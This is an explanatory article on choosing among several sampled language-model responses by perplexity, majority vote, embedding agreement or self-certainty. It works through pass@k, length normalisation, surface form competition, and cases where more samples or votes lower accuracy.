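# Choosing the best of N language-model outputs by perplexity, agreement or self-certainty

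## Sampling many responses and picking one

Best-of-N selection can improve a language model's answers without changing the model. A user samples N responses (the candidates) to the same question, and a rule (the selector) returns one of them. This uses extra computation when the model answers rather than during training. It can help because a model that gets a question wrong on one try often gets it right on another, but it is hard to tell which tries are right. Perplexity, self-consistency and self-certainty are three selectors that try to pick a right answer using only the model's own output.

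### How a model produces a response

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In practice, models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens are mostly whole words. Tokens in other languages tend to be smaller, and Jurafsky and Martin count 27 in a 12-word German sentence. A model's vocabulary is the set of all tokens it can produce, commonly around a hundred thousand.

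At every position in the text the network outputs one real number for each token in the vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. A function by the name of softmax turns them into probabilities: it exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials, so that token $j$ with logit $u_j$ gets

$$p_j = \frac{e^{u_j}}{\sum_k e^{u_k}}.$$

The resulting probabilities, one per token and adding up to 1, form the next-token distribution. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the text so far is "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary has only four tokens. Logits of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

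A decoding method chooses each token from the network's probability distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which tends to give generic and repetitive text. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so "all" comes up 44 times in 100. With either method, the chosen token is added to the text and the network computes a new distribution for the next position. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

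The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. If "all" has probability 0.44 and "the" has probability 0.77 after it, the continuation "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. These products shrink quickly as responses get longer. A response of 1,000 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of roughly 10⁻³⁰¹. The natural logarithm of the probability, called the log-probability, is easier to work with because logarithms turn the product into a sum. The two tokens of "all the" contribute −0.82 and −0.26, for a total of −1.08. A log-probability is never above zero, and values nearer zero mean more probable text.

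Sampling directly from the next-token distribution occasionally produces an odd token. Each unlikely token is rare, but the vocabulary contains so many of them that their combined probability is significant. Two settings make this happen less often.

Temperature is a number that divides every logit before the softmax. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution by widening the differences between logits, while a temperature above 1 flattens it. In the four-token example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59 and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, while at 10 the four tokens are almost equally likely. As the temperature approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

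Top-p sampling, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, drops the tail, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. In the example, sampling with p = 0.9 keeps "all", "the" and "your", whose probabilities total 0.92, and rescales them to 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16. The set may hold a single token at positions where the distribution is peaked, and hundreds where many continuations are reasonable.

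Both settings change the distribution that the sampler draws from but not the model's logits, which matters for any selector that uses probabilities. Top-p gives most tokens in the vocabulary a probability of exactly zero. Zero has no logarithm, so a score that takes logarithms across the whole vocabulary has to use the distribution from before top-p is applied.

Repeated samples differ because each token is drawn at random and becomes part of the context for every later one. If one candidate starts solving a quadratic equation by factoring and another starts with the general formula, almost everything that follows will differ. Temperature controls how much the candidates vary. At temperatures close to 0, they are nearly identical and a selector has little to choose between, while too high a temperature produces varied candidates with many mistakes.

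Even at temperature 0, repeated requests to a commercial service can return different text. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering post from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this mainly to server load. Computers round when they add numbers of different sizes, so the order of the additions affects the result. The number of requests a server processes together can change that order, which shifts the logits slightly. This makes results harder to reproduce, but it is a poor source of variety, so best-of-N selection relies on deliberate sampling.

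### The floor and the ceiling

Standard Best-of-N selection draws N candidates independently from the model, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) both define it this way, using scores from a reward model, a second network trained to rate responses. In *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) use the term more loosely, for generating several candidates and selecting among them. This looser sense can include majority voting, which scores final answers rather than individual candidates.

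Pass@1, the accuracy of one randomly drawn candidate, is the baseline for any selector. Drawing N candidates and picking one at random gives the same accuracy, however large N is, so a selector that does not beat Pass@1 gains no accuracy from the other N − 1 samples.

The upper number is the share of questions for which at least one of the N candidates is correct. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, call it coverage. Work on code generation usually calls it pass@k, where k is the number of samples, and Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, describe it as the score of an oracle that picks the best sample with prior knowledge of the tests. No selector can exceed it, because a selector only returns something already in the pool. (A method that reads the candidates and writes a fresh answer could, but that is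 no longer selection.)

Suppose that each candidate answer to a question is right with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The chance that eight candidates are all wrong is 0.7⁸, or about 0.058, so the pool contains a correct answer 94% of the time. Picking one of the eight at random succeeds 30% of the time, so a selector can improve on random choice by at most 64 percentage points.

If each candidate has a 30% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct rises from 51% with two candidates to 76% with four, 94% with eight and 99.7% with sixteen. This is the ceiling on the accuracy of any method that picks one candidate. The average share of correct candidates stays at 30% however large the pool is. A pool of eight typically has two or three correct candidates and five or six wrong ones, and correct candidates form a majority only about 6% of the time. On a harder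 question that the model gets right once in a hundred tries, a hundred candidates include a correct one 63% of the time, but typically only one, alongside 99 wrong ones.

When $s$ is the average accuracy on a whole benchmark, the formula $1-(1-s)^N$ for $N$ candidates gives only an upper bound if questions differ in difficulty, as Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts*. Suppose a model always solves three questions in ten and never solves the other seven. Pass@1 is 30%, and no selector can raise accuracy above that for any $N$. If the model instead solves half the questions with probability 0.6 and never solves the rest, Pass@1 is again 30%, but the ceiling for eight candidates is about 50%, far below the 94% given by the formula. Selection can improve accuracy only on questions that have both right and wrong candidates, so two benchmarks with equal Pass@1 may leave very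 different room for improvement.

Measuring the ceiling takes some care too. Chen and colleagues sample more candidates than they need, n of them, count the c correct ones, and compute the proportion of all possible groups of k that contain at least one correct candidate:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

averaged over questions. With two correct candidates out of eight, 15 of the 70 possible groups of four contain none, which gives 79%. The tempting shortcut is to take the observed success rate of 0.25 and compute 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. On average that shortcut comes out too low.

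A high ceiling can also overstate the model's ability. On a multiple-choice question with four options, eight random guesses include the right letter 90% of the time. This counts as a success when the ceiling is calculated, but a selector could pick the right letter from those guesses only by luck. In short-answer formats, some of the gap between Pass@1 and the ceiling comes from such lucky guesses, and no selector can reasonably be expected to close that part.

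A selector's accuracy depends on how its score relates to correctness. *Majority of the Bests* (2025) describes the two extremes for reward models, and they apply to any score. A perfect score is always higher for a correct candidate than for an incorrect one, so choosing by it reaches the ceiling. A score that is independent of correctness does no better than random choice, so its accuracy equals Pass@1. Most real scores fall between these extremes, but a score that tends to be higher for wrong candidates than for right ones lowers accuracy below Pass@1.

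### Doing without a trained judge

Some tasks come with a checker that can stand in for the oracle, such as a proof assistant for formal proofs or a test suite for programs. Using a checker where one exists removes most of the difficulty of selection. Bay and Yearick point out that few tasks have one, and that many checkers test only a proxy for correctness, since a wrong program can pass a finite set of tests. Code also often comes without tests. Chen and colleagues give the example of an autocomplete tool, which should show the programmer one completion and has no tests to run on it. Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling*, give the intermediate steps of software agents as another example. Choi and Li (2026) observe in *ModeX* that open-ended writing has no canonical answer to check against.

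The usual substitute is a reward model. Kang and colleagues object first that an effective reward model often needs as many parameters as the model it evaluates, and that it must be trained. It then has to process all N candidates for every question. Prompting a language model to compare the candidates avoids the training but still adds computation at each use.

Reward models can also be unreliable on responses unlike those in their training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, gives the example of length. If people preferred longer responses in the training data, a reward model may learn to give verbose answers high scores. A model with good average accuracy on held-out comparisons can still fail systematically on one group of prompts.

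Best-of-N selection makes such errors worse because it returns the highest-scoring candidate. Each score is in effect the candidate's true quality plus some error, so the top candidate may be very good or may just have a very favourable error. A larger N gives more chances for the latter, a problem called reward hacking. *From Curiosity to Caution* cites work finding that averaging several reward models reduces reward hacking without eliminating it, though averaging also multiplies the compute needed. Dropping the reward model saves its compute and training data, but the same problem arises with a score computed from the model's own probabilities, because picking the maximum favours candidates with favourable errors whether or not the score was trained.

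What remains in favour of untrained selectors is mostly practical. The probabilities are a by-product of generating the text, so reading them off costs almost nothing, and no one has to collect preference data or train a second network for each new task. The three differ in what they need:

- Perplexity picks the candidate whose tokens the model found most probable on average, and needs only the probability of each token that the model generated.
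- Self-consistency picks the final answer that most candidates share, and needs no probabilities but does need answers that one can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters.
- Self-certainty picks the candidate whose next-token distributions are on average furthest from uniform, and needs the full distribution at every position, which is available to anyone running an open-weight model but not through a service that returns just the few most probable tokens.

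## Perplexity: picking the most probable text

A perplexity selector returns the candidate with the highest probability per token under the model that wrote it. Take a question $x$ and a candidate $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$. The model gave token $y_i$ the probability $p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$, where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. The summed log-probability of the candidate is

$$S(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}).$$

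The average log-probability is the sum divided by the number of tokens, and perplexity is the exponential of the negative average:

$$A(y) = \frac{S(y)}{n}, \qquad \text{PPL}(y) = e^{-A(y)}.$$

If every token has probability 0.5, the average log-probability is −0.69 and the perplexity is 2, so the text is as hard to predict as a series of coin flips. A perplexity of 1 would mean that every token had probability 1.

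Perplexity falls as the average log-probability per token rises, so choosing the candidate with the lowest perplexity is the same as choosing the one with the highest average, as Kang and colleagues point out. They negate perplexity so that a higher score means more confidence. Choosing by summed log-probability is a different rule because the sum depends on length.

### Sum or average

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) note in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* that a softmax never gives any token a probability of exactly 1. Every token's log-probability is therefore negative, and the sum of log-probabilities falls with each token added. An extra line of working always lowers a candidate's sum, even if the line is correct and easy to predict.

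In the made-up example below, the sum picks the short answer and the average picks the worked solution.

| Candidate | Tokens | Sum | Average | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer, every token at 0.6 | 10 | −5.11 | −0.51 | 1.67 |
| Worked solution, every token at 0.8 | 40 | −8.93 | −0.22 | 1.25 |
| Short answer plus 10 filler tokens at 0.99 | 20 | −5.21 | −0.26 | 1.30 |

In the last row, ten tokens of filler lower the short answer's perplexity from 1.67 to 1.30 without adding any content. This is a weakness of the average, because any stretch of text that is more predictable than the rest of a candidate improves that candidate's average.

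Dividing by the number of tokens is called length normalisation. Stahlberg and Byrne call it a heuristic without a probabilistic justification, since the average of the tokens' log-probabilities, unlike their sum, is not the logarithm of an actual probability. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) also calls it a heuristic, and credits Malinin and Gales with popularising it for measuring a model's uncertainty.

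Whether the average or the raw probability works better depends on the task. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) used GPT-3 to score the options of multiple-choice questions. On HellaSwag, where the model must choose how a passage continues, the largest GPT-3 got 77.2% right with the average and 57.6% with the raw probability. On the easier half of ARC, a set of school science questions, the raw probability did better, with 73.5% against 67.0%. Another language model wrote HellaSwag's wrong endings, and many of them read strangely, so a measure of how natural a text is does well there. Holtzman and colleagues suggest two reasons why the average might help. The model may waste a little probability on irrelevant tokens at every position, and this loss builds up with length. Alternatively, a text's length may roughly track how improbable the text would be without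 the question, in which case dividing by length partly corrects for rare wording.

Chen and colleagues compared average and summed log-probability for best-of-N selection on code. They sampled programs from Codex, an early OpenAI code model, for the 164 Python problems in the HumanEval benchmark. Picking the program with the highest average log-probability beat picking one at random, while picking by the sum could do slightly worse than random. Chen and colleagues don't explain the second result, but a likely reason is that the sum favors shorter programs, and a function that skips a special case is shorter than one that handles it. With Codex-S, a version trained further on correct standalone functions, a single sample solved 37.7% of the problems, and the program with the highest average among 100 solved 44.5%. An oracle that picked a correct program whenever there was one would have solved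 77.5%, so picking by the average closed about a sixth of the gap. It also beat a rule that used a second model to judge how well the problem description could be recovered from each program.

Averaging can overcorrect for length. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) plotted several confidence scores against response length for Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, on translation, summarisation and the grade-school word problems of GSM8K. The model looked less confident in longer responses when scored by the sum, but more confident when scored by perplexity, even though accuracy on GSM8K tended to fall with length. To correct for this, they fit a straight line to score against length and use each response's distance from the line. These trends compare responses to different questions, and harder questions need longer solutions, so the trends do not directly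 show how length affects the choice among candidates for one question.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) found that many automatic measures of correctness depend on output length, as the summed log-probability does, which can make the summed log-probability look better than it is. This matters less in mathematics, where a grader can compare final answers.

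### Why fluent text scores well

Language models are trained to predict text that people have written, so a token gets a high probability if people often continue the preceding text with it. A true continuation gets a high probability when it is also the common one, as it is after "2 + 2 =". But most tokens in a response affect its wording rather than its answer, and perplexity gives each of them the same weight as a token that decides the answer.

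Suppose a 200-token solution depends on one digit, and the model gives the right digit probability 0.8 and the wrong one 0.1. Writing the wrong digit lowers the sum of the log-probabilities by 2.08 and their average by 0.010. If the wrong solution also uses stock phrases that raise the probability of its typical token from 0.80 to 0.82, its average rises by 0.025, so it is chosen over the right one. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* describes TokenSAR, a score that is one attempt to deal with this. TokenSAR weights each token according to how much the meaning of the response changes without it.

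A mistake also has little effect on the perplexity of later steps, because the steps that follow from it are easy to predict. Kang and colleagues show two solutions to a quadratic equation, one of which goes wrong in its first step. The later steps of both have about the same perplexity. This is a single example, but Kim and Kim (2026) tested several benchmarks in *Reasoning or Fluency?*. They disrupted the links between reasoning steps while keeping the wording fluent, and found that probability-based selection lost little accuracy.

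Repetition and copying can make perplexity extremely low, because text that has already appeared is very easy to predict. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports the perplexity of a handful of continuations under the open model OLMo2-13B. Perplexity was lowest for one that repeated itself and one with very simple vocabulary and structure. Subordinate clauses and richer vocabulary raised perplexity. It was highest for a short, well-formed sentence that used the word "carrot" in an unexpected place. Longer texts tend to have lower perplexity, partly because a short text has little context to make new words predictable.

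### One answer in many wordings

A language model assigns probabilities to strings of text, and one answer can be written as many strings. A correct answer's probability is split among its wordings, so each wording may be less probable than a wrong answer that has only one natural wording. Holtzman and colleagues call this surface form competition. For the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 assigns "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but it assigns "Canada" a higher probability than "U.S. of A.". In another of their examples, the prompt "The bar closed because" can be continued with "it was 3 AM", which has a log-probability of about −16, or "it was 3:30AM", which has one of about −20. The second is some 55 times less probable, although it is just as good an explanation.

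This can make a selector worse than no selector. Suppose the correct answer to a question has six wordings with probability 0.10 each, a wrong answer has one wording with probability 0.25, and the remaining 0.15 is spread thinly over other wrong answers. All the wordings have the same length, so the sum and the average rank them the same way. Pass@1 is 60%. With eight candidates, the pool contains the 0.25 wording 90% of the time, and the selector picks it whenever it appears. Accuracy falls to 10% at most, and it gets worse as N grows. A vote over final answers would usually get this question right, because it counts all six wordings as the same answer.

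Holtzman and colleagues correct for wording by dividing the probability of an answer given the question by its probability after a bare prompt that leaves the question out:

$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{bare}})}.$$

An answer then scores well if the question makes it much more likely than it would otherwise be. With the largest GPT-3, this scoring raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%, but lowered it on HellaSwag from 57.6% to 53.5%.

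Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when surface form competition can change a model's choice. If the top option has probability 0.55 and the next 0.35, all other strings share the remaining 0.10. Even if all of that belonged to rewordings of the second option, its total would be 0.45 and it would still lose. When they listed the options in the prompt and added two solved examples, this argument ruled out any effect on at least 95% of questions for instruction-tuned models. Moving more probability onto the listed options did not reliably raise accuracy, and for some models it lowered it. So surface form competition probably explains only part of what goes wrong when probability ranks multiple-choice options. This argument offers little reassurance about free-form solutions, because there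 is no list of options to hold the probability, and a solution of several hundred tokens can be worded in a vast number of ways.

### When the most probable text is a bad one

Machine translation researchers found that the most probable output can be a bad one before best-of-N selection became common. Translation systems usually look for a probable output with beam search, which extends a fixed number of partial translations and keeps the most probable ones. Stahlberg and Byrne wrote a search that is guaranteed to find the single most probable output, and ran it with an English-to-German model on 2,169 sentences. The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences, and for almost all of those longer than 40 tokens. Exact search scored 2.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, while beam search scored 30.3, so the system worked only because beam search failed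 to find the most probable output.

Length normalisation fixed most of this problem. Exact search with length limits was fast enough to run on about half of the test set. On that half, exact search scored 27.2 with the summed log-probability and 36.4 with the average, while beam search with the sum scored 37.0. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that normalisation gives translations of roughly the right length but does not fix the fault in the model.

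In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) argue that a perfect model would have the same problem. Suppose a sentence has 20 equally good translations, but the training data sometimes contains one of ten junk outputs instead. A good translation remains the most probable output as long as junk makes up less than a third of the data. A scientific abstract might have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good versions, in which case junk would have to make up less than about 8 × 10⁻³⁰ of the data. The probability of good text is spread over so many wordings that almost any junk output is more probable than each of them, even if the model would almost never produce it when sampling.

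Yoshida and colleagues then searched for the most probable responses of LLaMA-7B, a general-purpose model from Meta, to 1,000 instructions. The most probable response was empty for 70.7% of them, compared with 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Most of the prompts for which LLaMA's response was not empty asked for a fact with a single answer. These non-empty responses often repeated the prompt. Length normalisation does not help against such copying, because a copy can be as long as a proper response.

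A best-of-N selector compares only N samples, which will rarely include an output that the model produces once in a million tries. Its performance therefore depends on how quality changes over the range of probabilities that samples typically have. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* using GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. They had 146 crowdworkers rate 100 continuations of short prompts. Ratings rose with summed log-probability up to about −58 and then fell, a pattern the paper calls the likelihood trap. The continuations in the main experiment were all 30 tokens long, so the sum and the average rank them identically, and −58 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7. For a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons football team, a reasonable continuation had a log-probability of −74 (perplexity 12), while one that soon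 went back to repeating the prompt had −14 (perplexity 1.6).

Fewer than 0.5% of the samples lay beyond the peak, so a single sample is almost always on the side where more probable means better. The chance that a pool contains at least one sample from beyond the peak grows with N. At a rate of 0.5%, it is 10% for 20 samples and 87% for 400. A selector that takes the most probable candidate will pick such a sample whenever there is one.

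*Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020) reports a similar result for Meena, a chatbot that drew N replies and returned the most probable. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020) calls this method sample-and-rank. Increasing N from 1 to 20 improved a human rating of how sensible and specific the replies were by about 10 percentage points, but with 400 samples the replies made less sense than with 20. Zhang and colleagues used a different model and different ratings, so their 0.5% may not apply to Meena, but the likelihood trap would produce the same pattern of a gain at small N and a loss at large N.

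### Long and unfinished solutions in mathematics

These older results concern translation, prose and conversation, where quality is partly a matter of taste. Kang and colleagues instead studied mathematics problems that have a correct answer. They drew 64 candidates per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On Level 4 of MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels, they compared the perplexity of correct responses, incorrect responses, and responses with no final answer that a program could extract. Perplexity did not clearly separate correct from incorrect responses, and choosing by low perplexity disproportionately favoured those with no extractable answer. On a second benchmark, LiveBench-Math, perplexity fell as responses got longer, so by this measure the model looked more confident in long responses.

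Kang and colleagues explain that a response often has no answer because the model began to repeat itself, stopped early, or produced a very long chain of reasoning that ignored the required format. Fewer than 2% of responses to the easiest MATH problems had no answer, so they attribute the failures on harder problems mainly to the model's limited ability. A model that cannot solve a problem may fall into a loop, and a loop is easy to predict. They cite *Mirostat* (2020), a paper on controlling perplexity during sampling, for the link between low perplexity and repetition, and for the finding that perplexity falls as the output gets longer when top-p sampling uses a low p. They also consider the rise and fall that Zhang and colleagues found consistent with their own results.

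The explanation fits the evidence, but Kang and colleagues did not test it by separating loops from early stops and measuring the perplexity of each. Their length plot pools all the questions in the benchmark, as the plots of Vashurin and colleagues do, so part of the trend may come from some questions needing long solutions full of predictable algebra.

Perplexity did help when N was small. In Kang and colleagues' accuracy test on LiveBench-Math, selecting by perplexity did better than taking the first response with an extractable answer, but it stopped improving after about 16 candidates. They had already removed responses without an answer, which kept perplexity from selecting them, one of its worst faults. Without this filter, perplexity would probably do worse. Filtering takes almost no work when the answer has a fixed format.

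Other work has also found perplexity useful. *ReThinker* (2026), a system for scientific reasoning, has a selector that rechecks its choice of answer over several rounds. Correct answers clustered at low perplexity. Starting from 141 correct choices, a selector given perplexity gained seven in the first round, while one without it lost some. This suggests that perplexity can help another selector, but it doesn't show that the answer with the lowest perplexity is the best. For code, *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2025) calls a model's own generation probabilities a strong way to rank its programs, but adds that this depends on how well that model's probabilities reflect correctness.

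Perplexity also takes almost no compute. Unlike a vote, it can rank programs or essays that share no final answer, even when there are only two candidates.

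## Self-consistency: picking what most candidates agree on

Self-consistency counts answers instead of scoring texts. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed it for questions with a short final answer. A program reads the final answer $a_i$ from each of the N candidates, for example by taking the first number after the words "The answer is", and the selector returns the answer with the most votes:

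$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

where $\mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$ is 1 if candidate $i$ gave answer $a$ and 0 otherwise. Most papers call this a majority vote, although the winner only needs more votes than any other answer, not more than half. To get a full response rather than a bare answer, one can return any candidate that ends in the winning answer.

A vote needs at least three candidates to help, because two candidates either agree or tie. If each is right with probability $p$ and a coin flip breaks ties, the accuracy is $p^2 + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 2p(1-p) = p$, which is the same as Pass@1.

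Wang and colleagues start from the observation that a hard problem often has several valid routes to its one right answer. Their hypothesis is that mistaken routes are less likely to end at the same answer, so errors scatter while correct solutions pile up. The vote in effect adds up the probability of all the routes. If $r$ is the reasoning text before answer $a$, then the share of votes that $a$ receives is an estimate of

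$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r, a \mid x).$$

A vote adds up all the outputs that reach the same answer, whatever their wording or method, so it avoids the surface form competition that can distort perplexity rankings.

The original experiments used 40 samples per question. Voting raised the GSM8K accuracy of PaLM-540B, a 2022 Google model, from 56.5% with greedy decoding to 74.4%. Greedy decoding is a stricter baseline than Pass@1 because a random sample is usually worse than the greedy response. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) reports both baselines for GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, where a random sample scored 68.5%, greedy decoding 73.4% and a vote over eight samples 78.5%. Gains are smaller when single samples are already good. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested open-weight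 models that reason at length before answering. Their single samples were right on about 95% of MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and a vote over eight samples added 1.1 percentage points.

### What the vote converges to

As N grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the model gives that answer, so the vote eventually picks the model's most frequent answer. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) give a short proof in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* Let $a^*$ be the most frequent answer and $a$ any other. Each candidate scores +1 if it gives $a$, −1 if it gives $a^*$ and 0 otherwise. By the law of large numbers, the average score approaches $P(a) - P(a^*)$, which is negative, so the chance that $a$ gets more votes than $a^*$ goes to zero. If there are finitely many possible answers, the chance that any of them gets more votes than $a^*$ also goes to zero.

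The proof does not depend on an answer being correct. As *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) explains, the chance that a correct answer gets more votes than a wrong one therefore tends to 1 if the model gives the correct answer more often, to 0 if it gives it less often, and to ½ if the two are equally likely.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer with probability 0.40 and each of three wrong answers with probability 0.20. The model is wrong more often than right, but each wrong answer is less common than the correct one. Picking the most common answer, with ties broken at random, raises accuracy from 40% with one candidate to 58% with eight and about 99% with a hundred, approaching 100% as the number of candidates grows.

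Now suppose the correct answer has probability 0.30, one wrong answer has 0.45, and the remaining 0.25 is spread over many rare answers. Voting over eight candidates gives 31% accuracy, about the same as a single candidate, because discarding the rare answers roughly offsets the wrong answer's lead. Accuracy then falls to 22% with 20 votes and 4% with a hundred, and it tends to 0 as more are added. The ceiling rises, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct candidate. A pool of a hundred almost certainly contains about thirty, but the vote usually selects the wrong answer.

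Whether the correct answer wins the vote depends less on the overall error rate than on how the errors are spread across the wrong answers. A correct answer with probability 0.10 can win a large vote if no wrong answer has a probability above 0.02, which is possible when the answer is a number. On a four-option question, the correct letter needs more than a quarter of the votes to win, and may need almost half.

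### More votes help easy questions and hurt hard ones

Chen, Davis and colleagues call a question easy if the vote settles on the correct answer as the number of votes grows, and hard if it settles on a wrong one. They measure difficulty as the probability of the most common wrong answer minus that of the correct answer, so hard questions have positive difficulty. More votes improve accuracy on easy questions and reduce it on hard ones, so accuracy on a benchmark that contains both can be higher with a few votes than with many.

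In one of their simulated settings, every question has two possible answers, and the model is right with probability 0.85 on easy questions and 0.40 on hard ones. If 60% of the questions are easy, accuracy changes with the number of votes as follows.

| Votes | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 40% | 67% |
| 3 | 94% | 35% | 70% |
| 5 | 97% | 32% | 71% |
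| 9 | 99% | 27% | 70% |
| 101 | 100% | 2% | 61% |

Easy questions reach their limit quickly, because 0.85 is far from one half. Hard questions approach theirs slowly, so most of the damage comes later. For mixtures that rise and then fall in this way, with a share $\alpha$ of easy questions and accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, Chen, Davis and colleagues derive the best number of votes:

$$K^* = 2\,\frac{\log\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{2p_1-1}{1-2p_2}\right)}{\log\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1(1-p_1)}}.$$

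Here this comes to 5.2, which is consistent with the table. The formula requires an estimate of how difficulty varies, which comes from some questions with known answers.

The same rise and fall appeared when GPT-3.5 was tested with 2 to 1,000 votes on AVeriTeC, a set of 500 claims to fact-check with four possible verdicts. On one of the hard claims, the model gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and one particular wrong verdict 56% of the time. GPT-3.5 is an old model, but the mathematics applies to any model, and the pattern has appeared since. Althoubi cites a 2026 study by Bahuguna that tested two models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting lowered accuracy on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for the other.

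### Asking a model which response is most consistent

Essays, summaries and programs have no short answer to count, so a method has to judge whether candidates say the same thing in different words. It sorts them into clusters, which are groups of candidates it treats as equivalent. In an ordinary vote, a cluster is the set of candidates with the same final answer. Programs can be tested fairly strictly by running them all on the same inputs and grouping those with identical outputs. For other text, methods differ in how they judge whether two candidates agree.

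Universal self-consistency, the method of Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, puts all the candidates into one prompt and asks the language model to select the most consistent response by majority consensus. It needs no program to extract answers, and it can handle cases that exact matching cannot. In one example, the candidates are lists of names, and no two lists are the same. The model picks the list whose names appear most often in the others.

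With eight candidates, this method scored almost as well as an ordinary vote on tasks where both were possible. Google's PaLM 2-L scored 90.2% on GSM8K with it and 90.4% with the vote. On database queries, GPT-3.5 scored 45.5% without running any code and 45.6% with a vote over the queries' results. Shuffling the candidates made little difference. With 16 candidates, accuracy on GSM8K fell, which Chen, Aksitov and colleagues attributed to the longer prompt and to language models' imperfect counting.

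In *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, Oh and Lee (2025) found that universal self-consistency picked a member of the largest group 72% of the time, compared with 64% for a random pick, when given ten candidates per MATH problem from Llama 3.1 8B. They also point out that the model sometimes reasons about which response is correct rather than which is most common. That can improve accuracy, but it means the model is partly acting as a judge and may have the same biases as one.

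### Measuring agreement with embeddings

Another approach turns each candidate into an embedding, a list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for those at right angles.

Latent Self-Consistency, Oh and Lee's own method, gets the embeddings from the model that wrote the candidates. It appends six special tokens to each finished response, averages the model's internal representations of those tokens, and scales the result to length 1. Candidate $i$ then gets the score

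$$w_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} e^{S_{ij}/0.5},$$

where $S_{ij}$ is its cosine similarity to candidate $j$. The exponential gives more weight to close neighbours. A similarity of 0.9 contributes 6.0 and one of 0.3 contributes 1.8, so a candidate scores better with a few near-duplicates than with many vague resemblances. A refinement estimates the size of the largest group. It finds the best average similarity that any candidate has to its K nearest neighbours, increases K until this value drops most sharply, and compares candidates using only the neighbours before the drop.

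This method needs some training, but no labels showing which answers are correct. Oh and Lee trained only the embeddings of the six tokens, so that responses with the same final answer move closer together and those with different answers move farther apart. The basic version picked a member of the largest group 94% of the time on MATH, which was part of the training data, and 80% of the time on HumanEval, which was not. It added at most 0.9% to the running time, while universal self-consistency added 7% to 18%.

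Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, use an off-the-shelf embedding model without further training. Their method starts with each candidate in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. It then picks the number of clusters with the best silhouette score, which is high when candidates are close to their own cluster and far from the others. Finally, it returns the candidate nearest the centre of the largest cluster.

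On MATH-500, clustering did only slightly better than returning the candidate nearest the centre of the whole pool, while returning the farthest candidate scored nearly 20 points lower in large pools. The embeddings therefore distinguish typical candidates from odd ones, but possibly not one answer from another. Ontalvilla and colleagues also found that embedding only the final answers gave results close to an ordinary vote, while embedding full solutions did consistently worse. They attribute this to differences in wording and in the structure of the reasoning.

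This kind of agreement can also be used to produce training labels. *Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for tasks such as translation, where responses would almost never match exactly, by scoring them on sentence-embedding similarity.
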